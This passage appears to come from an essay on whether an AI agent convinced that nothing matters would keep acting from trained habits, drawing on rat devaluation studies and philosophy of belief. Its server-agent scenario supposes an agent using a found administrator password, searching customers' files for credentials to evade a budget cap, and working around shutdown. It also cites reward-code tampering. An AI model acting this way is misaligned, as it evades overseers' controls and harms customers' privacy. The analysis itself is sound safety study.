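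That is correct, but his argument relies on that view, so he would still have to give up its conclusion. Replying that error theorists don't fully believe what they say is also risky. If carrying on as before showed that someone wasn't a real nihilist, nobody could be a counterexample, so Kahane needs some other sign of belief. Devaluation experiments have one, because the experimenter can put the food in front of the rat and see whether it eats.

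### Bodily drives and trained habits

Kahane expects some motivation to survive the loss of beliefs about value. People's aversion to pain, hunger and cold, and their attraction to physical pleasure, should remain because they probably never depended on such beliefs. He doubts that moral principles, long-term plans or personal projects would survive. He quotes Tolstoy, who wrote that during a crisis he could still breathe, eat, drink and sleep, but had no desires that he would have thought it reasonable to fulfil.

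Habits seem to belong with the drives. Kahane's test for what would remain is whether it depends on beliefs about value, and a habit, by definition, doesn't depend on the current value of its outcome. His argument also doesn't apply to habits because it concerns what people care about, and a person can habitually do something they don't care about.

Unlike hunger, which returns by itself, a habit needs a cue. People often encounter the cues for their habits because they are pursuing some larger goal, as Tom encounters his fridge because he wants a pleasant evening. If those larger goals faded, many human habits would lose their cues. But an AI agent gets many of its cues from users' requests and the output of other programs, which would keep coming whatever the agent had concluded.

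Animal habits may also depend partly on bodily drives. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, note that changes in an animal's drives directly affect its habits, though the value of the particular outcome does not. An AI has no hunger or thirst, and it is unclear whether its trained responses need anything similar to sustain them.

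Kahane also describes patients who lost nearly all motivation after brain damage. One of them, a 60-year-old who had been an active university professor, would sit silent and motionless in front of the doctor, waiting for the first question. When asked what had been going on in the meantime, the patient always reported having had no thoughts at all. Kahane does not claim that a philosophical argument would do this to anyone, but the case shows that a person can stop acting on their own initiative and still respond to prompts. Answering a question is not necessarily a habit, though, and brain damage is very different from a change of mind.

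### When rats have to taste the reward again

Kahane's argument concerns what would happen to someone who fully believed that their goals were worthless. The rat experiments raise the further possibility that the actions that earn a reward can continue unchanged after the reward loses its value.

In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson asked whether making a rat ill after it has drunk sugar solution is enough to make it work less for the solution. As Balleine and colleagues recount, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for the solution in a single session. The experimenters then made some rats ill at once, which causes an aversion, and others only after a delay, which does not. Before the test, some rats in each condition drank the solution again, while others drank water. In the extinction test, only one of the four groups showed an effect of devaluation:

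| Illness after the session | Drink before the test | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sugar solution | Reduced |
| Immediate | Water | Not reduced |
| Delayed | Sugar solution | Not reduced |
| Delayed | Water | Not reduced |

If the illness had taught the rats that the solution was a sign of sickness to come, those that became ill at once should have pressed less regardless of what they drank afterwards. Balleine and Dickinson proposed instead that devaluation takes two steps. First, the illness creates a hidden link between the solution and nausea. Then, when the rat next drinks the solution, it tastes bad, and the rat learns that it is no longer worth working for. This second step is called incentive learning. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture slides on the experiment, quotes their conclusion that rats "must also have an opportunity to contact the reinforcer"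 after the aversion has formed. Most experiments that use illness pair it with the food several times, so the rats taste the food again without any special arrangement.

Burton and Balleine list similar results for rewards that lost or gained value through fullness, thirst, drugs, changes in temperature and sexual motivation. For example, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry did not press less as soon as they were no longer hungry. They first had to eat that food when they weren't hungry.

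In Robert Rescorla's experiments, however, a single illness made rats work less for the food paired with it, even though they hadn't tasted that food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close each action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After training with water, the rats earned sugar solution in one session and then became ill either immediately or six hours later. In an extinction test the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much.

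A second experiment used another 16 rats, all of which became ill immediately. Half then drank the sugar solution again in the training box, with the lever and chain removed, and the other half drank water. The rats that had tasted the solution again performed the first action less often than the others. Tasting it again did not affect the second action, which the illness had evidently already reduced. Both actions declined when the solution was available again as a reward.

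Balleine and colleagues suggest that two processes are involved. Cues near the reward, such as the sight of the last lever, may become linked to it and prompt the animal to act, and illness removes this prompt at once. An action further from the reward depends more on the value the animal has learned by consuming the reward.

*Preference vs Aversion* recounts a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday. He ate watermelon for the first time, later drank red wine and was ill. The next day he was thirsty and readily walked back to the watermelon stall, but his appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he took a bite he found he had an aversion to them. He had still wanted watermelon as he walked there, and the aversion affected his behavior only once he reached the stall.

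Some changes in value affect behavior immediately. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rats learned that when a small stick came out of the wall, a disgustingly salty liquid would follow. The experimenters then gave them drugs that cause a craving for salt. The rats almost immediately ran to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. Byrnes suggests that inborn brain circuits can respond to a bodily need when the outcome is only moments away, but not when several steps come before it. Few such evolved reactions could help an AI act on a philosophical conclusion.

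Long experience with a reward can also make incentive learning harder. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and tested them when they were less hungry. After moderate training, rats pressed less if they had already eaten some pellets while less hungry, but after longer training this experience had no effect. A second study found that the difference depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than on how much they had practised pressing. In a third, eating more pellets while less hungry did reduce pressing in overtrained rats, so their persistence had been due at least partly to how firmly they had learned that the pellets were good.

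### What the second taste suggests about a verdict

An AI's verdict that its goals are worthless might be like the rat's aversion before the second taste. The rat would dislike the sugar solution if it drank it, but the value that controls its pressing hasn't changed. An AI might argue well that its goals are worthless, and rate them low, while the process that selects its actions still uses the old values. If distance from the outcome mattered as it did for the rats, the verdict would affect early preparations, such as obtaining a password, less than the final step of a project.

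The comparison has a serious weakness. Nobody can tell a rat that the sugar solution is bad, but people can act on such information without first experiencing the outcome. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues told students that gold would now reduce their payment, most of them sharply cut back on earning gold. A language model can also stop a task after reading that the customer has cancelled it.

But the students who were told that gold had become a bad way to get money still wanted money. Concluding that nothing matters would make the money worthless too. Nobody in these experiments lost a final goal, one valued for its own sake, because of an argument. Food aversions give some reason to doubt that an argument would always have this effect. *Preference vs Aversion* quotes the psychologist Michael Domjan's observation that they can conflict with what a person believes made them ill. Someone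 may know that the wine was to blame and still be unable to eat watermelon. An argument may sometimes fail to remove a liking in the same way.

It is also hard to say what the equivalent of tasting the sugar solution again would be for an AI. The solution seemed different to the rats after their illness, and they learned from that difference. If a coding agent finished its work after deciding that the work was worthless, it would see the same message as before, that all checks had passed, and nothing in that message would confirm its judgment. Such messages came with reward in training, so seeing one again might even prompt the agent to continue.

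### Automatic reactions to a new goal

A verdict that a goal is worthless might change an agent's automatic reactions as well as what it thinks when it deliberates. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) argue in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* that people's automatic reactions can follow a new goal. Many psychologists have assumed instead that deliberate evaluations are model-based and automatic ones are model-free, so that a quick feeling about an option reflects only how rewarding it was in the past.

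Melnikoff and Kurdi ran three online experiments with 2,572 people in total. The first, with 751 people, repeated earlier work in which participants chose between two imaginary groups. One group led to a certain shape and then to a gain of points, and the other led to a different shape and a loss. When the experimenters switched what the shapes led to, people's automatic preference between the groups didn't change. The participants also judged the group that had originally brought gains to be morally better, and the switch didn't change this judgement either. Their automatic preference, which had looked like evidence of model-free evaluation, may therefore have reflected a belief about the groups' characters.

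The second experiment, with 989 people, replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. Participants used one or the other to power a machine that gave a piglet either food or water. Either the food made the piglet grow and the water made it shrink, or the reverse. For 20 rounds, participants tried to grow the biggest piglet. The experimenters then told some of them that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. These participants watched ten more examples of what food and water did, without seeing the pinecones or seeds, and then took a test of automatic evaluation.

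The test measured how quickly people sorted pictures and words. People who automatically prefer pinecones tend to respond faster when pinecones share a key with pleasant words than when seeds do. The average preference for the fuel that had made the piglet grow was 0.38 when nothing had changed, 0.22 after the goal changed, and 0.21 when the goal stayed the same but food and water swapped effects.

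A third experiment used a different test. The 832 participants saw a picture of a pinecone or seed for 75 milliseconds, then an abstract painting, and judged whether the painting was pleasant. Without any change, they judged paintings pleasant 21 percentage points more often after a picture of the original growth fuel, but after either change the difference was 3 points.

These results count against the idea that a new goal can affect only deliberate thought. But the participants had practised for just 20 rounds, and the experiments measured how they evaluated the fuels, not whether a well-practised response would continue. They also had a new goal to adopt, whereas concluding that nothing matters doesn't provide one. Before the test, those with the new goal saw the piglet grow or shrink ten more times, each time with a message about whether this was now desirable. This in effect exposed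 them to the outcome again, so the experiments don't show that announcing the new goal would have been enough to change their evaluations.

Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest that model-based evaluation may be automatic, or that people may update stored values from imagined experiences, as in the Dyna algorithm. They have not tested which explanation is right.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Philosophers have disagreed about how to describe people whose reactions contradict what they say. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler considers visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble. Gendler says they have an "alief" that they are in danger. An alief is an automatic cluster of an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act, triggered by something in the person's surroundings or mind. It can persist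 even when the person has no doubt about the facts.

On this account, an AI could believe its goals were worthless while a familiar situation triggered something like an alief that there was work to do. Melnikoff and Kurdi's results suggest that such automatic reactions may sometimes adjust to a new goal. An alief also usually involves feeling, which a trained response to a cue may lack.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), is less willing to say that such a person simply has the belief. One of his examples is Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions to people consistently suggest otherwise. For Schwitzgebel, believing something means being disposed to act, react and reason in a range of ways that fit it. Juliet has only some of these dispositions, so he thinks it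 isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

Kahane relies on this work when he doubts that error theorists fully believe in nihilism. On Schwitzgebel's view, if an AI keeps pursuing goals it calls worthless, the pursuit counts against saying that it believes its verdict, so it is safer to say that it has judged the goals worthless. Finding out whether the judgement has had any further effect then requires testing the AI in situations where it has no practised response. One such test is whether, in a kind of choice it had never faced, the AI would give up something it was free to keep in order to bring about the outcome it called worthless. If it would, the goal has probably kept its value, and the AI's other persistent behavior need not be a habit.

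### Where a language model would keep the verdict

A language model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the record of what it has done and often its own reasoning. Its policy can be written

π_θ(a | x)

where θ stands for the weights, x is the context and a is the next action. If the model reasons its way to a verdict v, the verdict becomes part of the context, and the model chooses its next action from

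π_θ(a | x, v)

The weights are the same as before.

When an AI model writes that a goal is worthless, that conclusion can affect anything the model does afterwards in the same context, because the model can use all of the text there to choose each action. Unlike a rat that relies on model-free learning, the model doesn't have to unlearn an old cached value first. A single sentence could in principle change its plans, its tool use and its messages to other people.

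Whether concluding that a goal is worthless devalues it for a model depends on what training taught the model to do after reaching such a conclusion. Many training tasks reward a model for taking account of a cancelled order, but probably few require it to act on the conclusion that its goals are worthless. The rest of the context also stays in place, including the original task, the latest error message and a long record of steps that all lead towards the next one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a model correctly restated its new task and then immediately took the step that belonged to the old one. A model could likewise correctly conclude that its goal is worthless and still continue to pursue it.

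A model's conclusion that a goal is worthless also doesn't reach other conversations or other copies of the model, which have the same weights but different contexts. Software may even remove it from a long conversation by shortening the record or discarding earlier reasoning. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could write the conclusion down or send it to other agents, but each reader would have it only as text and might treat it as an instruction, a mistake or somebody else's opinion.

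Training could also build the verdict that a goal is worthless into a model's weights. Developers might train a model on documents that argue for the verdict, or on conversations in which earlier models reached it. The verdict could then influence every copy of the new model without appearing in the context. But the effect of the training would depend on the examples. Essays and conversations about worthless goals would make the model more likely to write similar text. They might also change how it works when it has a task and tools, but the training would not guarantee this. The new model could say in every conversation that its goals were worthless and still work much as the old one did.

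Developers could change the model's actions directly by training it on examples in which an agent says its goal is worthless and then stops work. This might well make the model stop, but not for the reason a rat stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the pellets. The training would have taught the model a new response to the situation, much as punishing each press could teach a rat to stop pressing. To devalue the goal itself, training would have to change how the model evaluates the outcome and let its actions change as a result. This is possible only if the model evaluates outcomes when it chooses what to do, and its essays and statements about itself cannot establish that it does.

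## What the habit model predicts for an agent that thinks nothing matters

Nobody has yet convinced a well-trained AI that nothing matters and recorded what it did next, so any prediction has to be inferred from work on animals, people and simpler agents. The habit model predicts that the AI would go on doing at least some of what training taught it. The danger depends on whether its habits are particular actions or the pursuit of particular goals, because only an AI that habitually pursues a goal would look for a new method when the usual one failed.

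### An AI that runs a company's servers

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to run its servers. Training rewarded the agent for acquiring spare computing capacity whenever space ran low. It also taught the agent to refuse certain requests, such as those to open customers' private files. The agent's weights are now frozen. Halfway through moving the payroll records to new machines, the agent concludes that nothing matters, including this job. The conclusion stays in its context, along with the job's instructions and the record of its work so far.

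What an agent does after concluding that nothing matters depends on what has been driving it. If it has only simple habits, each familiar cue still triggers its practised response. If it selects goals by habit, as people seemed to in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, a cue makes it adopt a goal, such as getting more capacity, and it then plans how to achieve that goal without asking whether it is worthwhile. Or the agent may still want some things because those desires never depended on a belief that they were valuable. The conclusion might also remove its motivation altogether.

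Four events would help to tell these four hypotheses apart. The agent receives a storage warning like thousands it handled in training. The company introduces a weekly auction, new to the agent, in which departments bid for capacity. For an hour, the agent receives no alerts or messages but can still act. Finally, an engineer writes that she is about to shut the agent down. The table gives the behavior to expect under each hypothesis if it alone is true.

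| Hypothesis | Storage warning | New auction | Quiet hour | Shutdown notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple habits | Rents a machine in the usual way | Tries the old rental command or does nothing | Does nothing | Gives its trained response, which may be to save its work and stop |
| Habitual goal selection | Adopts the goal of getting capacity and finds a way | Learns the rules and bids | Finishes any goal it has already adopted, then waits | Stops if the notice triggers the goal of stopping; otherwise may work around the shutdown to finish its current goal |
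| Surviving desires | Rents a machine if that serves something it still wants | Bids if that serves something it still wants | Looks for ways to get what it wants | Resists if shutdown would frustrate a desire and resistance seems likely to work |
| Loss of motivation | Ignores it | Ignores it | Does nothing | Neither resists nor saves its work |

An observer would learn little from the storage warning, since three of the four agents might rent a machine. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the same action can come from a habit, a goal or both at once. The auction is a better test for simple habits, because the old command no longer works. The observer would need the quiet hour to distinguish habitual goals from surviving desires. But a half-finished job is itself a cue, so the agent would have to start in a new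 context containing little besides the verdict.

Kahane accepts that people who believed in nihilism would still find intelligent ways to get whatever they still cared about. He can't rule out that their concerns would remain but no longer move them to act, although he knows of nobody who has defended that view. He expects the concerns that survive in people to be mostly bodily. An AI might instead keep wanting an outcome that training taught it to pursue directly, without believing that the outcome was good. Such a desire would differ from a habitual goal because the AI would still give things up for the outcome in choices it had never practised.

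An agent might also carry on because it was not completely sure of its verdict. Suppose it is 99% confident that nothing matters. If it is right, there is nothing to be said for or against any action. If it is wrong, finishing the payroll move is worth 10 and abandoning it is worth −5. The expected values are then

finish: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

abandon: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−5) = −0.05

Finishing has the higher expected value, as it would at any confidence in nihilism below 100%. Kahane cites a related argument by Jacob Ross that we have practical reasons to reject nihilism because it gives us no reason to choose one option over another. An agent that reasoned this way would behave just as before, but through planning rather than habit. Kahane expects a strong suspicion that nothing matters to weaken people's concerns, so they may not reason this way, but an AI that chose by expected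 value could.

### Power-seeking

An agent with simple habits would keep acquiring things in the ways it had practised. Suppose it rents a machine after every storage warning, and a faulty sensor starts sending a warning every hour. An agent that wanted room for the payroll records would stop once it had enough. The habitual agent could rent 24 machines a day, because its response doesn't depend on what the machines are for. This could be expensive, but the company could end it by repairing the sensor or capping the agent's budget. An agent driven only by simple habits would not look for a way around the cap.

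An agent that habitually pursued capacity might treat the cap as an obstacle. It could ask the finance department for more money, persuade another team to lend it machines, or use an administrator's password it had found in an old file, even if it had never done any of these things in training. An observer would probably conclude that the agent had an important use for the machines, but it might have none.

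How far this went would depend on the habitual goal. An agent whose goal was to find enough space for the current job would stop once it had found it, while one whose goal was to have more capacity might never stop. Either could be less strategic than an agent with a lasting ambition, because if it adopted goals only when cues appeared, it would have little reason to prepare for next year unless one of those goals was long-term.

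Some experiments suggest that training can teach more than a fixed set of actions. The maze agents trained by Brown and Young found new routes to objects from an earlier stage of training. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues that trained language models on tasks in which they could earn the reward without doing the work. In rare cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. These experiments show that what a system learns to pursue can lead it to new actions. Neither experiment made the outcome worthless, so they don't show that a system would continue the pursuit after concluding that nothing matters.

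Even an agent with only simple habits could add to someone else's power. It might be very capable and still respond to requests. Anyone who knew which requests worked could use its abilities, and the agent would have no purpose of its own that might conflict with theirs.

### Moral constraints

If the server agent refuses requests to open private files out of a habit formed in training, it should keep refusing after it concludes that nothing matters, just as it should keep responding to storage warnings. But the refusal may not last if the agent refuses because it judges that customers' privacy matters, just as Kahane expects people's moral principles to fade.

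But losing its reason to refuse doesn't give the agent a reason to open the files, since reading them is no better than leaving them alone if nothing matters. The danger comes from whatever still drives the agent. If it pursues capacity by habit but respects privacy for reasons it now rejects, it will keep pursuing capacity without that restraint. If instead the refusal is the habit and the pursuit of capacity depended on the rejected reasons, concluding that nothing matters should make the agent safer.

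A further problem arises if the agent pursues capacity as a habitual goal but has only a simple habit of refusal. It might decide to search customers' files for a password that would give it access to more machines. The habit of refusal is triggered by a request to open the files, and nobody has made one. An agent that hadn't concluded that nothing matters could have the same gap, but if it still cared about privacy, it might notice that its plan violated the customers' privacy.

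Developers try to shape the values a model acts on as well as its responses to particular requests. Brown and Young give Constitutional AI and character training as examples of training aimed at values. An AI that understands why privacy matters should handle unusual cases better than one that only recognizes forbidden requests. However, the habit model predicts that it would also be more likely to lose its restraint if it concluded that nothing matters. Training both values and responses might help, because the trained refusals could still cover familiar cases if the AI stopped accepting the reasons for them.

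An agent that accepts shutdown because it thinks human oversight is important might lose that reason if it concludes that nothing matters. An agent with a well-practised response to shutdown notices might still stop out of habit. The same conclusion would also remove any reasons the agent had to resist, so an agent without other motivation should be easy to turn off.

### When only part of the agent changes

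Deciding that nothing matters could change how the agent chooses its jobs without changing how it responds to alerts. Suppose the agent cancels the payroll move as worthless, and its usual clean-up routine deletes the half-finished copy. The deletion triggers a missing-data alert, so the agent restores the copy, as training taught it to do. It then returns to its list of jobs, again judges the move worthless, and deletes the copy a second time.

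This might look like confusion or indecision, although each step follows from a stable rule. In tests by Wan and colleagues, one of the planners that moved back and forth had a similar problem, because it had updated its values only for the places it visited. An agent in this state might be worse at carrying out a long plan than one that had ignored the verdict completely, but it could still do a lot of damage.

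More random behavior could arise if every option lost its value and the agent still had to choose one. Some agents give each option a score Q and choose option a with probability

P(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b)

where the sum covers every available option b. Suppose continuing the payroll move scores 5, asking for help scores 3, and deleting the records scores −5. The agent then continues about 88% of the time, asks for help about 12% of the time, and deletes the records about once in 25,000 choices. If the verdict sets all three scores to 0, each option has a probability of one in three. The agent has no wish to delete the records, but it no longer has anything that steers it away from doing so.

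This applies only to agents that score their options explicitly. A language model usually produces its next action directly from its context, and adding the verdict that nothing matters to that context probably would not make every command equally probable, because its training would still favor some actions over others. For most current agents, the conflict between cancelling and restoring therefore seems a more likely source of erratic behavior.

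### Objections to the habit model

Many capable agents reason before each action, which a rat pressing a lever presumably doesn't do. An agent that writes out its reasons before renting a machine could notice that it no longer has a reason to rent it. But training also shapes the reasoning. If training rewarded the agent for reviewing the job, checking for errors and choosing the next step, it might go through the same routine after concluding that nothing matters, without considering whether the job was worth doing. *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022) extends model-free learning from actions to mental operations, which would allow ways of thinking to become habitual too.

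Deliberation can also rely on old values. An agent using the plan-until-habit strategy studied by Keramati and colleagues could correctly work out that renting a machine would let it finish the payroll move, but still assign finishing the move the value it had before the agent concluded that nothing matters. This only partly answers the objection, because an agent that reasons at every step has many more chances to apply that conclusion than one that never reasons. The habit model is therefore less convincing for such an agent than for a rat.

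Another objection is that people usually override a habit once they notice it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow the example of a professor who walks to his usual entrance even though he knows builders have closed it. When he realizes his mistake, he goes to another door because he still wants to get in. If he no longer cared about his work or anything else, the closed door would still stop him, but he would have no reason to try another.

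Laboratory studies of overriding habits give people a goal that can compete with the habit. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people carry out goal-directed actions that either matched or conflicted with a habitual sequence. An agent that thought nothing mattered would have no competing goal. It also might not get tired or bored, which are reasons for people to stop even when they have nothing better to do. Results from people may therefore underestimate how long such an agent would persist. Someone else could still interrupt it if training had given it a reliable response to being told to stop.

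A third objection is that animals' habits fade when rewards stop. That fading requires learning, so the habits of an agent with frozen weights can't fade this way. The agent can still respond to a record of failure in its context. If training taught it to give up after three failed attempts, it may do so. But in a new session without that record, it will start with the same tendency as before, and usually without the belief that nothing matters.

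Later training could weaken the habit or strengthen it. If developers trained the next model to imitate records of the agent's work that included pointless rentals, the new model would get more practice at renting machines. To avoid this, they would need to remove those examples or train a different response.

Finally, modern agents train on many kinds of tasks, and varied experience often keeps animals goal-directed, so there is good reason to doubt that a broadly trained agent would have many rigid habits. Yet persistence also grew when Liu and colleagues trained a model on three environments together, though less than with separate training. In ALFWorld, the household environment, the model seldom repeated the old action after this joint training, but only 13.3% of its responses matched a next step the researchers had verified for the new task. Other steps may also have been acceptable,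 but an agent that doesn't repeat its old action isn't necessarily following its new task.

Three environments offer little variety compared with the training of a leading model, so this result can't establish what happens at a larger scale. Variety could also discourage simple habits while encouraging habitual goals. If a thousand different projects all go better with more computing capacity, but no single way of getting it works every time, training on them would favor an agent that can pursue capacity by many routes. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents trained on a greater variety of object features went on to pursue a wider range of objects. Varied training therefore makes the server agent less likely to repeat one rental command forever, but it gives less reassurance that the agent would stop pursuing capacity.

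### The missing experiment

Schulz and Scheuber have outlined a devaluation experiment for AI agents to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people, overly strong habits and overly weak goal-directed control. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by changing its reward without comment or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

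A version of this experiment could test what happens when an agent reaches the conclusion by argument:

1. Train copies of a model to do two jobs in a simulated office: restoring photographs for a museum and translating letters for a library. Each job has its own commands and result, and both earn the same reward. Give one copy 200 rounds of practice, for example, and another 20,000.
2. Freeze the weights. Before any work arrives, lead the model through an argument that restored photographs are worthless, and let it state its own conclusion. In half of the runs, argue against the translations instead. Give a control group an equally long argument about something unrelated.
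3. Check that the outcome has lost its value. Offer the model choices it has never practised, such as how much of a budget it could otherwise keep it would give up for one more restored photograph. The amount should fall for photographs but not for translations.
4. Check that the model knows which commands produce which result, and that both copies can still follow an argument on another subject. Long training might have damaged this ability.
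5. Send requests for both jobs in the same context as the argument. The model can do either, both or neither, and it doesn't see any results or rewards.
6. Repeat the test with a new route to each result, such as different software or a colleague whose help the model has to request.

The argument in the second step should not mention the commands, ask the model to stop, or say that the museum has cancelled its order. The model may have learned in training to stop after messages like these, however much it values the photographs. The third step needs real choices because a model could repeat the argument's conclusion and still value the photographs as much as before.

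The translation job shows whether the model has become less active in general and whether it can manage the new route at all. Arghal and colleagues first gave their agent standard capability tests, because an agent that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. They also changed its surroundings without making the task harder or easier, and the new routes here should likewise keep the difficulty the same.

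If both copies restore fewer photographs by either route but continue to translate letters, the argument has affected their actions, and the habit model has failed for that amount of training. If only the copy with long training keeps restoring photographs, and only with the familiar commands, a simple habit is the best explanation. If that copy also finds the new route, habitual goal selection becomes more likely, provided its choices in the third step showed that the photographs had lost their value.

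Both copies might instead persist about equally. Schulz and Scheuber would count this as evidence of weak goal-directed control, especially if the model knew little about which commands produced which results. Habits formed within the first 200 rounds could produce a similar pattern, so the experiment should also include an untrained copy and copies with several amounts of training in between.

Unlike rats, language models are trained on text about habits, so a model might persist because that is what a well-practised character in a text would do. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and found that none had used a test to rule out this kind of explanation for a model trained on text. They also examined one study in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read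 relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the size of both changes from the texts alone.

One proposed control is a told copy, a copy of the model that reads a description of the training history but doesn't receive the training. If the told copy also keeps restoring photographs, the result may come from what the model has read about practice rather than from practice. The experimenters would first have to show that the copy can use such a description in another task.

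The most direct test would be to switch off the pathway from cue to response in the network. If the agent then stopped restoring photographs but continued to translate letters, the result would closely resemble what happened when researchers quieted the habit circuit in overtrained rats and mice. Schulz and Scheuber point out that this test is possible only if researchers can separate the agent's habitual and goal-directed components.

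The experiment should also compare tests in which the model can reason at length with tests in which it must act immediately. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after it, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly, but those who had only been told no longer reacted when it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously. An argument might likewise change what an agent does after reflection without changing its immediate responses.

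A second version would replace the argument about photographs with one that nothing matters. The translations would then lose their value too, so the model would have no worthwhile task to switch to. If the model abandoned the photographs in the first version but continued both jobs in the second, the availability of a worthwhile alternative would explain much of the difference. The experimenters would also need a new way to check whether the argument had worked, because a model that thought everything was worthless would have no reason to prefer keeping its budget to spending it on photographs.
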